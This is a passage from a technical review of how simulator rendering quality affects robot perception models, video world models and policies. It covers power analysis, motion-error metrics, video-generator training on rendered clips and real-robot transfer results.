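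The unpaired formula gives the number of questions in each group, and the paired one gives the number of pairs. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the smallest difference that each design would usually detect, assuming again that $\sigma = 0.35$ and $\rho = 0.8$:

| Analysis | 50 questions | 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 20 points | 11 points |
| Paired | 9 points | 5 points |

The applicable column depends on whether Wang and colleagues combined the three lengths. The conference version of the paper suggests they did, because it shows just one bar for each model, task and rendering, with no division by length. However, the text refers to results "across" step lengths, which could mean separate tests of 50 questions. The camera results also suggest combined lengths. The paper reports a 13-point drop there as significant, which it would be with 150 questions per group (p-value about 0.001)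 but not with 50 (about 0.06).

The test therefore probably used 150 questions per group and could detect a difference of about 11 points. In practice, the smallest detectable difference may be closer to 13 points, because mixing easy three-frame questions with hard nine-frame ones spreads the scores further. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 770 questions per group with the unpaired test but about 154 pairs with the paired one, so by this estimate Wang and colleagues already had almost enough questions for the paired test.

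The correlation of 0.8 is also an assumption. It will be lower if the model gives different answers to identical images, which an experimenter can check by running the baseline twice. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting the same five-point effect would take about 385 pairs.

Questions from the same episode are not fully independent. An episode with 30 key frames can supply up to 593,775 six-frame questions, but they all show the same kitchen and mostly the same objects. If rendering affects questions from one episode in similar ways, each extra question adds less information. With five questions per episode and a correlation of 0.1 between their score differences, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, from 154 to about 216. Adding new episodes would help more than taking more questions from the same 29 episodes.

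### Testing for equivalence

An experimenter who wants to show that two renderings give the same result needs an equivalence test, because a high p-value is not enough. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In the usual version, called two one-sided tests, two renderings count as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

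With 150 paired questions and the same assumptions as before, the confidence interval extends 3 points either side of the observed difference. If the equivalence margin is five points, an observed drop of 1 point shows equivalence, because the interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 4-point drop. If the observed drop is 3 points, the interval runs from 0 to a 6-point drop, so the experiment shows neither a clear difference nor equivalence.

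With the unpaired analysis, the interval extends 6.6 points either side of the estimated difference, so it cannot fit inside a five-point margin even if the two average scores are identical. Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues could not have used this analysis to show that rendering changes the score by less than five points. An experiment would need about 168 pairs, or about 840 questions per group without pairing, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero.

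The right margin depends on what the experimenter wants to decide. On six-frame forward questions, GPT-5 mini scores about 30 points below people, so a five-point rendering effect would not change the conclusion that it is far worse. GPT-5 is less than one point ahead of GPT-5 mini on the same questions, so a five-point effect on only one of the two models could reverse their order.

### Whether the images or the reasoning limit the score

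Wang and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning has some support outside the rendering test. People score about 94 per cent on the same default frames, so those frames usually contain enough information to answer the questions. The models come close to people with three frames but fall far behind with nine. If poor rendering made each picture unreadable to the models, they should also do badly with three.

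But longer questions give a model more pictures to misread as well as more steps to follow, and the paper's error analysis can't separate these explanations. It classifies most of GPT-5's errors as omissions, where the model misses a change that happened, or hallucinations, where it reports one that didn't. But the model only returns an order, from which the analysis infers the changes. An action in the wrong place therefore counts as an omission at its correct position and a hallucination at another, which is why each type makes up exactly 41.8 per cent of errors in the inverse task. The counts would be the same whether the model misread an image or lost track of the sequence.

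Weak reasoning can also hide an effect of rendering. Suppose a model gets a step right only if it reads the images correctly and reasons correctly, and that the two are independent. If simplified rendering lowers the chance of reading the images correctly from 95 to 85 per cent, a model that reasons correctly half the time loses 5 percentage points of accuracy, while one that reasons correctly 95 per cent of the time loses 9.5. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini or InternVL3.5, both released in August 2025, may therefore be more sensitive to rendering because it makes fewer other mistakes.

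Answering the questions depends little on the details that a simplified renderer removes. Most key frames differ in obvious ways, such as an open door, a pineapple in pieces, or a knife that has moved from the counter to the gripper. Wang and colleagues also require the changed objects to be visible in both frames, except for events such as dicing. A missing contact shadow would matter more in questions about whether two objects are touching.

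Wang and colleagues also created a set of questions with key frames chosen for changes in contact as well as the usual facts. On the forward questions in this set, InternVL3.5 scored 90 per cent with three frames, 53 per cent with six and 32 per cent with nine. They tested this set only with the default rendering. It would be better for testing the effect of ambient occlusion or reflections, especially if people answered the same questions with each rendered version.

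The experiment also used still key frames, so it could not test for flicker, ghosting or other faults that appear only in motion. Wang and colleagues did not train or fine-tune a model on any of the renderings. They left out video generators because the output of these models often breaks the laws of physics and is difficult to score fairly. A video generator has to reproduce the surfaces and shadows in its input, so it could be much more sensitive to rendering than a model that outputs a list of numbers.

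### Restyled frames and real footage

The images from GPT-image-1 test something other than renderer quality. Wang and colleagues' prompt limited how much object outlines could change, but they report no measurements of whether the images met those limits. Image generators do not reliably keep to a pixel tolerance stated in a prompt, and Wang and colleagues note that such models often make mistakes with robot arms and grippers.

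The prompt also specified warm lamps, a blurred background, film grain and darker corners. A more realistic texture might raise the model's score while a misplaced gripper finger lowers it, leaving the average unchanged. Without the mask and contact checks described earlier, the null result for this version is weak evidence about the effect of realism.

Wang and colleagues also filmed real activities in a kitchen, at a dinner table and in a workspace. They selected the key frames and labelled the changes by hand, which gave 960 questions, or 60 for each combination of task and length. They tested only InternVL3.5, and the table compares its pairwise accuracy on these questions with its scores on the main simulated benchmark.

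| Frames | Forward, simulated | Forward, real | Inverse, simulated | Inverse, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| 6 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 9 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 31.0 |

They interpret the similar scores as evidence that the gap between simulation and reality is small. But the real questions involve different rooms, objects and events, so their difficulty may differ too. InternVL3.5 scored 18 points higher on the real four-frame inverse questions than on the simulated ones, which suggests that some of the real questions were easier. If so, this could have hidden a drop in scores caused by the change in appearance.

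Accuracy falls steeply with length in both real and simulated footage, and InternVL3.5 does better on the inverse task at every length, so the general pattern is not limited to simulation. Measuring the visual gap itself would require a simulated copy of each real scene, with the same objects in the same positions.

### Measuring changes in a robot's actions

A policy can respond to a change in appearance even when a question-answering model does not, because small differences in the policy's output change how the robot moves. The action-change test by Ding and colleagues measures this response by comparing a policy's planned actions for the same simulated states with different table and wall textures.

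Ding and colleagues tested 13 versions of a world-action model, a robot policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions. The versions differed mainly in how the team covered parts of the camera images during training. All 13 learned from RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with one fixed background. The action-change score measures how much background textures affected the policy's planned actions, with zero meaning no effect. It was calculated from the first 24 planned actions, using 100 states in ten tasks and five background textures.

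| What covered the training images | Action change | Success, familiar background (%) | Success, new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.247 | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| One random rectangle | 0.138 | 78.4 | 27.4 |
| Random pixels in one colour | 0.125 | 82.7 | 34.8 |
| Varied shapes in one colour | 0.083 | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| Varied, textured shapes in one camera view | 0.080 | 79.2 | 53.4 |
| Varied, textured shapes in all camera views | 0.056 | 80.2 | 58.1 |

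The success rate of the policy trained without covered images fell from 74.9 per cent to 7.6 per cent when only the table and wall textures changed. A good score on familiar images is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on new ones. Of the 13 versions, the one trained with random pixels scored highest on the familiar background, but it scored 16 points lower than the one trained with varied shapes when the background changed.

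Across all 13 versions, the correlation between action change and success on new backgrounds was −0.97. Versions whose plans changed less were nearly always more successful, though one had a slightly lower action-change score than another and also a lower success rate. Ding and colleagues trained each version only once, and all the versions compared here used the same underlying model.

Applying this test to renderer settings would take far less computation than a full set of robot trials. Rendering 100 states in five versions from three cameras would produce 1,500 images and take about nine minutes at robosuite's path-tracing speed of 2.8 frames per second. Ding and colleagues' full test of one policy on the familiar background took roughly 17 hours on four graphics cards.

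As with feature distances, it is useful to compare the change in the model's actions with the change caused by moving an object 1 cm. If switching off reflections changes the actions as much as moving a pan that far, the robot may well miss the pan's handle. Rendering the same states again with a different random seed shows how much of the change comes from grain alone.

A policy can have a low action-change score and still choose the wrong actions. For example, a policy that ignored the camera would score zero and fail most tasks. The correlation of −0.97 compares different policies under the same change in appearance, so it does not show that a rendering that changes one policy's actions more will also cause a larger drop in its success. Testing that would require running the same policy on complete episodes under several renderings.

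Ding and colleagues also ran 1,500 trials on a real two-armed robot. They compared ordinary training with training in which the varied shapes covered parts of every camera view.

| Test condition | Ordinary training (%) | Training with covered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance as in training | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7 | 78.0 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3 | 65.3 |
| Low light | 10.0 | 72.7 |
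| Extra objects | 49.3 | 56.0 |

Low light is the condition most like a change of renderer, because switching off indirect or ambient light also darkens the image. The drop from 80.7 to 10.0 per cent shows why testing a policy on simplified rendering requires an exposure-matched control. But these experiments changed the scene and its lighting, not how accurately the renderer calculated light. The size of these losses does not predict the effect of path tracing, because a new tabletop colour changes much of the image, whereas a missing contact shadow may change only a few hundred pixels.

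### Predicting outlines instead of pixels

In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) try to make a policy less sensitive to appearance by having its world model predict future segmentation masks, which contain no texture or shading, instead of future pixels. They argue that a model that predicts pixels must use part of its capacity on textures, reflections and lighting, which often have little to do with the next action.

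The model first learns to predict future masks from four earlier camera frames and a written instruction. In a second stage, it learns to produce robot actions from its learned internal features. The masks are necessary only in the first stage. On the robot, the model receives ordinary camera images, so a change in lighting or rendering can still affect its input.

Lou and colleagues report average success rates of 98.3 per cent on LIBERO and 68.3 per cent on RLBench, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of trials across four tasks on a real robot arm. When the researchers changed the background, lighting and object colours in the real-robot tests, the model handled the changes better than models that predict ordinary video.

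These results fit the idea that predicting pixels makes a policy depend too much on appearance. But masks also label which pixels belong to the robot and to the objects it has to handle, which a model trained only on video has to learn without labels. Some of the improvement may come from those labels and not from ignoring light and texture. Researchers could test whether predicting masks also makes a policy less sensitive to the renderer by giving both kinds of model path-traced and simplified images of the same states and measuring how much their planned actions change.

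## Training video models on cheap and costly renderings

Training a video generator on renderings that take less compute could affect both how its output looks and how things in it move. The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained a text-to-video generator on a mix of rendered clips and real video. Using less compute for the rendering halved the generator's success rate on gymnastics. Their clips showed people and objects, not robots, and no one appears to have published a robot world model trained with the renderer as the only variable.

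### Rendered clips of people and objects

Zhao and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter video generator already trained on more than 200 million real videos. They used the 3D program Blender to render 32,847 clips of still objects seen by a moving camera, and the game engine Unreal Engine to render 18,364 clips of people moving. They then continued training the generator on a mixture of these clips and real video.

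Human raters judged the results. Success rose from 9 to 61 per cent on gymnastics, from 30 to 86 on dancing, from 20 to 80 on shots in which the camera circles an object, and from 26 to 84 on placing a subject against a plain background, which makes it easy to cut out. In a separate comparison, the team made the rendering cheaper or used worse 3D models:

| Rendered training clips | Gymnastics (%) | Plain background (%) | Circling camera (%) |
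|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 83.3 | 95 | 85 |
| Low-cost rendering | 41.7 | 17.5 | Not reported |
| Low-quality 3D models | Not reported | 92.5 | 22.5 |

Only the plain-background task has results for both changes, and there simplified rendering did far more harm than poor 3D models. But the 92.5 per cent may overstate how well the poor 3D models worked, because Zhao and colleagues say the background usually came out plain while the objects in front of it often looked like cartoons.

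Training on simplified clips may even have lowered the score on that task, since the generator scored 26 per cent before training on any rendered video. On gymnastics, its 41.7 per cent is still well above the original 9 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from separate evaluations. The finished model scored 61 per cent on gymnastics in one, while the default version scored 83.3 per cent in the other.

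The paper doesn't define "low-cost". It lists a high and a low preset but gives no sample count, path depth or denoiser for the low one. For normal rendering, the team used Unreal's real-time lighting system, Lumen, at its highest quality, and Blender's path tracer, Cycles, with settings that balanced speed against realism. The gymnastics result therefore probably compares two quality levels of real-time lighting, rather than path tracing with something simpler. The result shows that a large enough drop in rendering quality can do serious harm, but not which missing effect caused the harm.

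The number of videos behind the table is also unclear. The general procedure was to generate two videos from each of ten prompts, or 20 videos per task. The plain-background and circling-camera scores are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit 20 videos with two raters each. The gymnastics scores would fit 20 videos with three raters each, or just 12 videos per version, with ten successes for one version and five for the other. With 12, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the gymnastics result could be chance. The plain-background drop is too large to be chance under either count. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of each difference may come from variation between runs.

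The raters' checklist covers missing limbs and unnatural changes to the body, but also whether the person looks animated. The lower gymnastics score could therefore mean more physical errors, more people who look like game characters, or both. The distinction matters for a robot world model, because a plastic-looking gripper that moves correctly may still be useful.

Camera placement and captions in the training data also affected the results. Bodies collapsed in 87 per cent of the generated videos when the virtual cameras were placed randomly, but in only 23 per cent when they faced or followed the person, as a professional's would. Captions that described each movement in detail, instead of in general terms, raised success on one dance move from 2 to 98 per cent. A laboratory may therefore gain more from improving its camera placement and captions than from paying for better rendering.

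### Tagging the rendered clips

One remedy that takes almost no extra work is to label the synthetic clips as artificial in their captions. Zhao and colleagues added words such as "animated" or "rendered", so that the generator could attach the artificial look to those words and the movement to the rest of the caption. Success on dance moves rose from 12.5 to 90 per cent. Listing the same words in the negative prompt, which describes what the output should not contain, raised it further, to 92.5 per cent.

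The gain from tagging, 77.5 points, happens to equal the loss from simplified rendering on plain backgrounds. The paper does not report results for tagged clips with simplified rendering, so it is unclear whether tags can make up for the simpler rendering.

The share of rendered clips also matters. Here success required following the prompt without any visible trace of the rendered look:

| Share of rendered clips | 3,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
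|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

If the batch size was constant, 15,000 steps with 10 per cent rendered video used as much of it as 3,000 steps with 50 per cent. The scores were close, at 60 and 55 per cent, so the total amount of rendered video may matter more than its proportion. Zhao and colleagues say the 50 per cent mixture stopped improving because, beyond some point, the generator starts to copy the rendered look, but the drop from 85 to 80 per cent is small enough to be chance.

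### Steering away from the rendered look with SimDrop

The other remedy, SimDrop, works while the generator is making a video. A diffusion generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the usual guidance method runs the model with the prompt and again with the negative prompt, then exaggerates the difference. SimDrop also subtracts a similar difference calculated by a second model, which has learned what rendered footage looks like. Zhao and colleagues write this as

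$$l_k = V_\theta(l_{k-1},t) \;-\; \alpha\, f(V_\sigma,l_{k-1},\hat t,\hat n) \;+\; \beta\, f(V_\theta,l_{k-1},t,n)$$

$$f(V,l,t,n) = V(l,t) - V(l,n)$$

Here $l_k$ is the compressed code for the video after step $k$, $V_\theta$ is the generator trained on the mixture, and $V_\sigma$ is the reference model. The prompt is $t$ and the negative prompt is $n$; the reference model receives the versions with hats. The new code is the generator's prediction, minus $\alpha$ times the push towards the rendered look, plus $\beta$ times the push towards the prompt. The team set $\beta$ to 7.5 and tried 0.1 and 0.2 for $\alpha$.

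The method depends on the reference model learning the look without the movement, so its training captions leave out whatever the main generator is supposed to learn. For example, the caption for a rendered backflip might mention the person and the room but not the backflip.

Suppose one number in the code controls how plastic the skin looks. The prompt raises it by 0.02 in the main generator, and guidance multiplies that increase to 0.15. If the prompt raises the same number by 0.5 in the reference model, SimDrop with $\alpha = 0.2$ subtracts 0.10, leaving an increase of 0.05. For a number that controls the position of a knee, the prompt should cause almost no change in the reference model, so SimDrop leaves the knee where it was. If the reference model has learned part of the backflip, SimDrop will also weaken the movement.

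Raters compared videos made with and without SimDrop. The paper's percentages are consistent with 38 comparisons at each setting of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, raters judged the SimDrop version better in 15, the same in 20 and worse in 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the counts were 10, 27 and 1. SimDrop needs four model evaluations per step instead of two, which roughly doubles the compute needed for generation if the reference model is as large as the main one.

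### What carries over to robots

Even the default clips had less realistic shading than real video, but the generator learned the movements from them and kept most of the realistic look from its earlier training. A robot world model might also learn motion from imperfect renderings if real video supplies the appearance. Tags and SimDrop could work for robot footage too, since neither depends on what the clips show.

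The size of the effect may be different for robot video. Many different videos would satisfy a prompt for a backflip, but a robot's recorded actions and starting frame allow much less variation. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, the cup must stay on the table. The rendered clips also showed one person or object at a time, with little of the contact between objects that makes up most robot work.

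Some robot world models try to learn motion from simulation without learning its appearance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimForcing*, first train a model on simulated clips of a robot with no objects or background. A second model then learns from real and simulated video while matching the first model's changes between neighbouring moments:

$$\Delta z_l = z_{l+1} - z_l$$

$z_l$ is the compressed code for moment $l$. If the simulation makes the robot's arm slightly too grey in every frame, most of that error cancels in the subtraction. A shadow that moves with the arm does not cancel, so a missing or badly rendered one could still mislead the second model. A robot policy that started from the world model averaged 89.2 per cent success on the LIBERO tasks, against 82.6 per cent for one that started from an ordinary video generator. The experiments did not compare different renderings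 of the simulated clips.

*Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) gives its world model a rendered video of the robot's planned movement, and the model generates the rest of the scene. It uses a separately trained renderer for each type of robot and keeps that renderer fixed. Huang and colleagues did vary appearance by comparing raw simulator frames with restyled video, but they trained robot policies, not world models.

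### An experiment with the renderer as the only variable

A direct test would train three world models on matched variants of the same simulated episodes: one on simplified renderings, one on photorealistic renderings, and one on a mixture. In the mixture, each episode should appear in only one rendering, chosen at random, so that all three models see the same number of clips. The models should also have the same starting weights, clip order, captions and number of training steps.

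Each model then predicts what happens in three sets of new scenes: simplified, photorealistic and real. It receives an opening frame in that set's style and a list of robot actions, and generates the frames that follow. The test should also include the original generator, before any training on rendered clips, if it can accept actions. The plain-background scores suggest that training on bad clips might give worse results than skipping that training.

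Training a fourth model could allow a comparison at equal rendering time. At robosuite's speeds, ray tracing produces about 20 frames in the time path tracing takes for one, so this model could train on about 20 times as many simplified episodes as there are in the photorealistic set. It would need more training steps to use them all.

*Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 326,000 training clips, each with 21 frames from each of two cameras, for a total of 13.7 million frames. Rendering that many frames on one graphics card would take about 57 days (roughly 1,360 hours) with path tracing, at 2.8 frames per second, and under three days with ray tracing. Training one version of the paper's smaller-budget model took about 270 hours of computing on A100 cards, so three training sets with three runs each would take about 2,430 hours. Training would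 therefore take more computing time than rendering, at least for simple scenes.

Repeated runs are essential because the effect could be small. An and colleagues measured improvements of 8.6, 8.0 and 6.4 per cent for their method in three runs that differed only in the random seed, so a difference of two per cent between renderers in a single run would be very little evidence of a real effect.

### Reading the results

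The numbers in this table are invented. They give the average error in the position of moving objects, in pixels, so lower is better.

| Pattern | Training clips | Simplified test | Photorealistic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | Simplified | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| | Photorealistic | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| | Mixed | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Reliance on appearance | Simplified | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
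| | Photorealistic | 4.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| | Mixed | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Models are best compared within a column, because they are all tested on the same images. Comparing along a row mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the test. Simplified frames, for example, may be harder for every model because they contain less information.

In the upper half of the table, each model is one pixel worse than the other on the rendering it did not train on, and the two are equally good on real footage. The models seem to have learned the same things about motion, and each does slightly worse when the rendering is unfamiliar.

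In the lower half, the model trained on simplified clips is three pixels worse on photorealistic images than the model trained on photorealistic clips, which is only 0.4 pixels worse on simplified images. The gap on real footage is 2.5 pixels. The first model's motion predictions seem to depend on features specific to its training images. For instance, contact shadows may cause errors because its training images had none.

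The opposite imbalance could arise if a model trained on photorealistic clips uses contact shadows to judge whether the gripper has reached an object, then does badly on simplified frames that leave them out. This is also reliance on appearance, but real scenes contain contact shadows, so relying on them could help on a real robot, and the real-world test shows whether it does.

Real footage looks more like path tracing than like simplified rendering, so some of the 2.5-pixel gap could also come from the simplified model's unfamiliarity with real images. To check, the experimenter can train both models briefly on the same small set of real clips and repeat the test. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 pixels, unfamiliarity caused most of it. If it stays near 2, the two models probably learned different things about how objects move.

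### Why image scores are not enough

Reporting image scores instead of motion errors could be misleading. A model trained on simplified clips might predict a pan's path perfectly but render the pan with flat shading. Its PSNR on real footage would fall, and the experimenter might conclude that the model had failed to learn motion.

FVD has a different weakness, because it compares whole collections of clips. In a test with 50 pushes to the left and 50 to the right, a model could send the object the wrong way every time, and its 100 clips could still match the real collection perfectly. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, reassigning generated clips to different actions leaves FID and FVD unchanged. In its tests on LIBERO-Plus, a varied version of LIBERO, the model with the best FVD (29.5,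 against 31.7 for the paper's own model) had a PSNR 1.5 dB lower than that model.

PSNR and LPIPS do compare each prediction with the correct outcome, but the background makes up most of the frame. To measure the moving objects alone, An and colleagues use a program that follows individual points through a video. They place a grid of points on the first frame, keep those outside the robot that move at least five pixels in the real video, and follow the same points in the generated one. The object-motion error is the average distance between the two paths:

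$$E_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(i,t)\in V}\big\|\hat p_{i,t}-p_{i,t}\big\|$$

$p_{i,t}$ is the position of point $i$ in frame $t$ of the real video, $\hat p_{i,t}$ is its position in the generated one, and $V$ contains the points and frames where the real point is visible. A separate robot error does the same for points on the robot. They compared four kinds of input to a video model, using real recordings from DROID, a dataset collected in many laboratories:

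| Input to the model | Object-motion error | Robot error | PSNR | LPIPS | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions as numbers | 5.89 | 4.73 | 24.29 | 0.059 | 11.3 |
| Rendered video of the robot | 5.13 | 1.82 | 26.69 | 0.045 | 8.0 |
| Rendered video of the robot, plus depth of the scene | 4.97 | 1.79 | 26.76 | 0.045 | 8.1 |
| Rendered video of the robot, plus predicted motion of points in the scene | 4.69 | 1.77 | 26.75 | 0.045 | 7.8 |

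Rendering the robot cut the robot error by 62 per cent but the object-motion error by only 13 per cent, so a model can move the arm correctly and still move the objects incorrectly. Adding depth to the rendered robot reduced the object-motion error by another 3 per cent. Adding the predicted points instead reduced it by 8.6 per cent, while PSNR rose by only 0.06 dB. On another real robot, adding the points reduced the object-motion error by 8.1 per cent, but FVD got slightly worse.

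For scale, repeating the first frame throughout gives an object-motion error of 12.43 pixels. Compressing and decompressing the real video with the model's own encoder gives 0.95, so errors much below one pixel are not meaningful. The tracker could be less accurate on grainy or flatly lit images. An and colleagues checked their results with a second tracker and with object masks, and got the same ranking. In a rendering experiment, the simulator provides every object's exact position, so the experimenter can measure the tracker's error separately for each rendering.

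### Whether the prediction follows the action

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, measure how closely the robot's grippers follow commands in generated videos. They replay each list of actions in the RoboTwin simulator to get the correct path for each gripper. A program then estimates each gripper's position and angle in the generated video, and they compare the estimated path with the correct one. Videos with a broken or missing arm receive a fixed penalty, because an estimated path would be meaningless.

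In these tests, Motus had a better FVD than CtrlWorld (107 against 114) but twice the path error, so FVD cannot replace measuring path error. Both were among six models trained only on expert demonstrations, all of which did worse when the actions differed from an expert's. A rendering experiment should therefore also include clumsy and failed attempts.

The program that estimates gripper positions is accurate to about 3.3 mm and 1.4 degrees on simulator footage. An experimenter would have to recheck that accuracy for each rendering, because a missing shadow or extra grain might cause errors in the program as well as in the world model.

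A correct hand path does not guarantee that the robot picks up the cup. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) defines action fidelity as whether changing the actions produces the right change in the objects and the task outcome. It measures this by running several robot policies in a world model and correlating their success rates there with their success rates on a real robot. For one world model, a new training method raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.79 on a DROID-style robot. On a two-armed robot, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.49 even though FVD got slightly worse.

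Such correlations can be very uncertain. The test used four saved versions of a policy on two tasks. If a correlation of 0.79 comes from eight pairs of success rates, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. Pooling results from several policies would narrow the interval.

The training method itself suggests a more direct measure for the rendering experiment. It adds small, known changes to the robot's actions and compares how the real and generated videos respond. Suppose $u$ is a random change in the length of a push, the cube really moves $\beta u + c$, and the generated cube moves $\hat\beta u + \hat c$. Then

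$$\text{Cov}\big(u,\;(\beta u+c)-(\hat\beta u+\hat c)\big) = (\beta-\hat\beta)\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Constant errors don't affect this measure. If a world model always draws the cube 2 cm too far to the right, that raises the object-motion error but has no effect here. Likewise, a scene that is uniformly too dark has no effect when the measure uses image features instead of positions. The measure captures only how strongly the outcome responds to the action. If an extra centimetre of push moves the real cube by 1 cm, a model trained on photorealistic clips might move it by 0.9 cm and one trained on simplified clips by 0.4 cm. The second model would be a poor guide to how hard the robot should push, even if its frames looked just as good.

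## Training perception models and robot policies for the real world

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether better rendering helps a real robot. They trained the same kind of policy on simulated images at three levels of rendering quality, and its average success rate on a real two-armed robot rose with quality from 15 per cent to 30 and then to 38. Varying the simulated scenes made a larger difference. Another team got good results on real robots with a renderer that probably did not use ray tracing. A developer therefore has to weigh rendering quality against variety in the training scenes.

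### Early results from detection and pose estimation

Tobin and colleagues argued for varied training images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and did not try to make the images realistic. Alghonaim and Johns report in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) that the network's average error on real images was 1.5 cm, but that it did not estimate the objects' orientation. The result showed that a network could locate real objects without photorealistic training images, but not whether photorealism would have helped.

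Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues tested this in *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (2019) with an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises. They placed 3D models of small objects in six detailed indoor scenes and rendered them with Arnold, a path tracer. On a 16-core machine, a low-quality image took 15 seconds and a high-quality one took 720 seconds. For comparison, they drew the objects in the same poses with a simple renderer, on top of random photographs.

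The table gives each detector's mean average precision on real photographs, out of 100. A detection counts only if the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes is at least 75 per cent of the area they cover together.

| Real test images | Network | Objects on random photographs | Low-quality path tracing | High-quality path tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineMod-Occluded | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
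| LineMod-Occluded | ResNet-101 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| Rutgers APC | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.0 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| Rutgers APC | ResNet-101 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 68.4 |

On LineMod-Occluded, higher rendering quality raised both networks' scores by five or six points. On Rutgers APC, which shows objects on a warehouse shelf, ResNet-101 gained three points and the other network lost one. Hodaň and colleagues suggest that low quality was enough for the shelf because its simple lighting and mostly matt materials kept even the low-quality images fairly clean. ResNet-101's gain makes this explanation less clear-cut than their discussion of the other network implies.

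The choice of scene mattered more. Rendering the shelf objects at high quality but in an unrelated room lowered the scores from 71.9 to 58.7 and from 68.4 to 51.6. ResNet-101 did slightly worse with the unrelated room than with objects on random photographs.

Hodaň and colleagues rendered every view at every quality, so their comparison used equal numbers of images and favoured the high-quality ones, which took longer to render. In one day their 400 machines could produce 48,000 high-quality images or 2.3 million low-quality ones. They did not test whether 48 times as many low-quality images would have worked as well.

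Alghonaim and Johns compared training sets that took equal time to render. They used the game engine Unity to produce images at eight quality levels and trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of simple shapes such as a cube. They trained each network on 30,000 images of one object at one quality level and tested it on 100 real photographs.

| Level | What changes | Sideways error (cm) | Depth error (cm) | Orientation error (degrees) |
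|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lamps or shadows | 4.37 | 12.46 | 13.0 |
| 2 | Lamps | 1.44 | 3.44 | 4.57 |
| 3 | Low-quality shadows | 1.40 | 3.22 | 4.14 |
| 4 | Medium-quality shadows | 0.83 | 2.73 | 3.52 |
| 5 | Basic anti-aliasing | 0.70 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| 8 | Better shadows and anti-aliasing, plus dithering | 0.53 | 2.38 | 3.08 |

Adding lamps produced about three-quarters of the total improvement in sideways position and nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in depth. Crude shadows barely helped, but moving to medium-quality shadows cut the sideways error by 41 per cent. Partway up the scale, the team also switched from Unity's basic renderer to its high-definition one, so the effect a step is named after may not always explain the change in error. They used one fixed random seed, and the errors varied widely, so the small gains at the highest levels could be due to chance.

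A level-1 image took 8.4 milliseconds to render and a level-8 image took 27.2. If a fraction $p$ of the images are level 8, the number that fit into a rendering time of $T$ milliseconds is

$$N = \frac{T}{27.2\,p + 8.4\,(1-p)}$$

An hour of rendering produces 429,000 fast-rendering images, 132,000 slow-rendering ones, or 275,000 if a quarter are slow. Under three time limits, making a quarter of the images slow ones cut the real-world error sharply, but increasing the share further had no consistent effect. The fast images had no lamps, so the result shows that including some well-lit images is much better than including none. Testing a mixture of levels 4 and 8 would be more relevant to the choice a robotics laboratory faces now.

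### Three grades of rendering on a real robot

Jin and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. They compared three presets, all with full domain randomisation:

| Preset | Ray tracing | Samples per pixel | Path depth | Denoising |
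|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Off | 4 | 4 | Off |
| Medium | On | 4 | 4 | Off |
| High | On | 32 | 8 | On |

The sample and depth settings probably have no effect in the low preset, because its renderer traces no rays. In a fourth condition, the team kept the high preset but made the physics unrealistic by cutting friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², and by making objects slightly bouncy.

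For each condition they ran 520 real trials of the cup task and 260 of every other task. Some used a standard setup, and the others changed the background, the lighting or the objects, or added irrelevant objects to the table. These success rates come from adding up the trial counts in the paper's appendix:

| Task | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | High, absurd physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
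| Click a bell | 13.1 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 40.4 |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 14.6 | 23.1 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| Strike a block with a hammer | 0.0 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Stack two bowls | 41.9 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Pick up two bottles | 6.2 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 11.9 |
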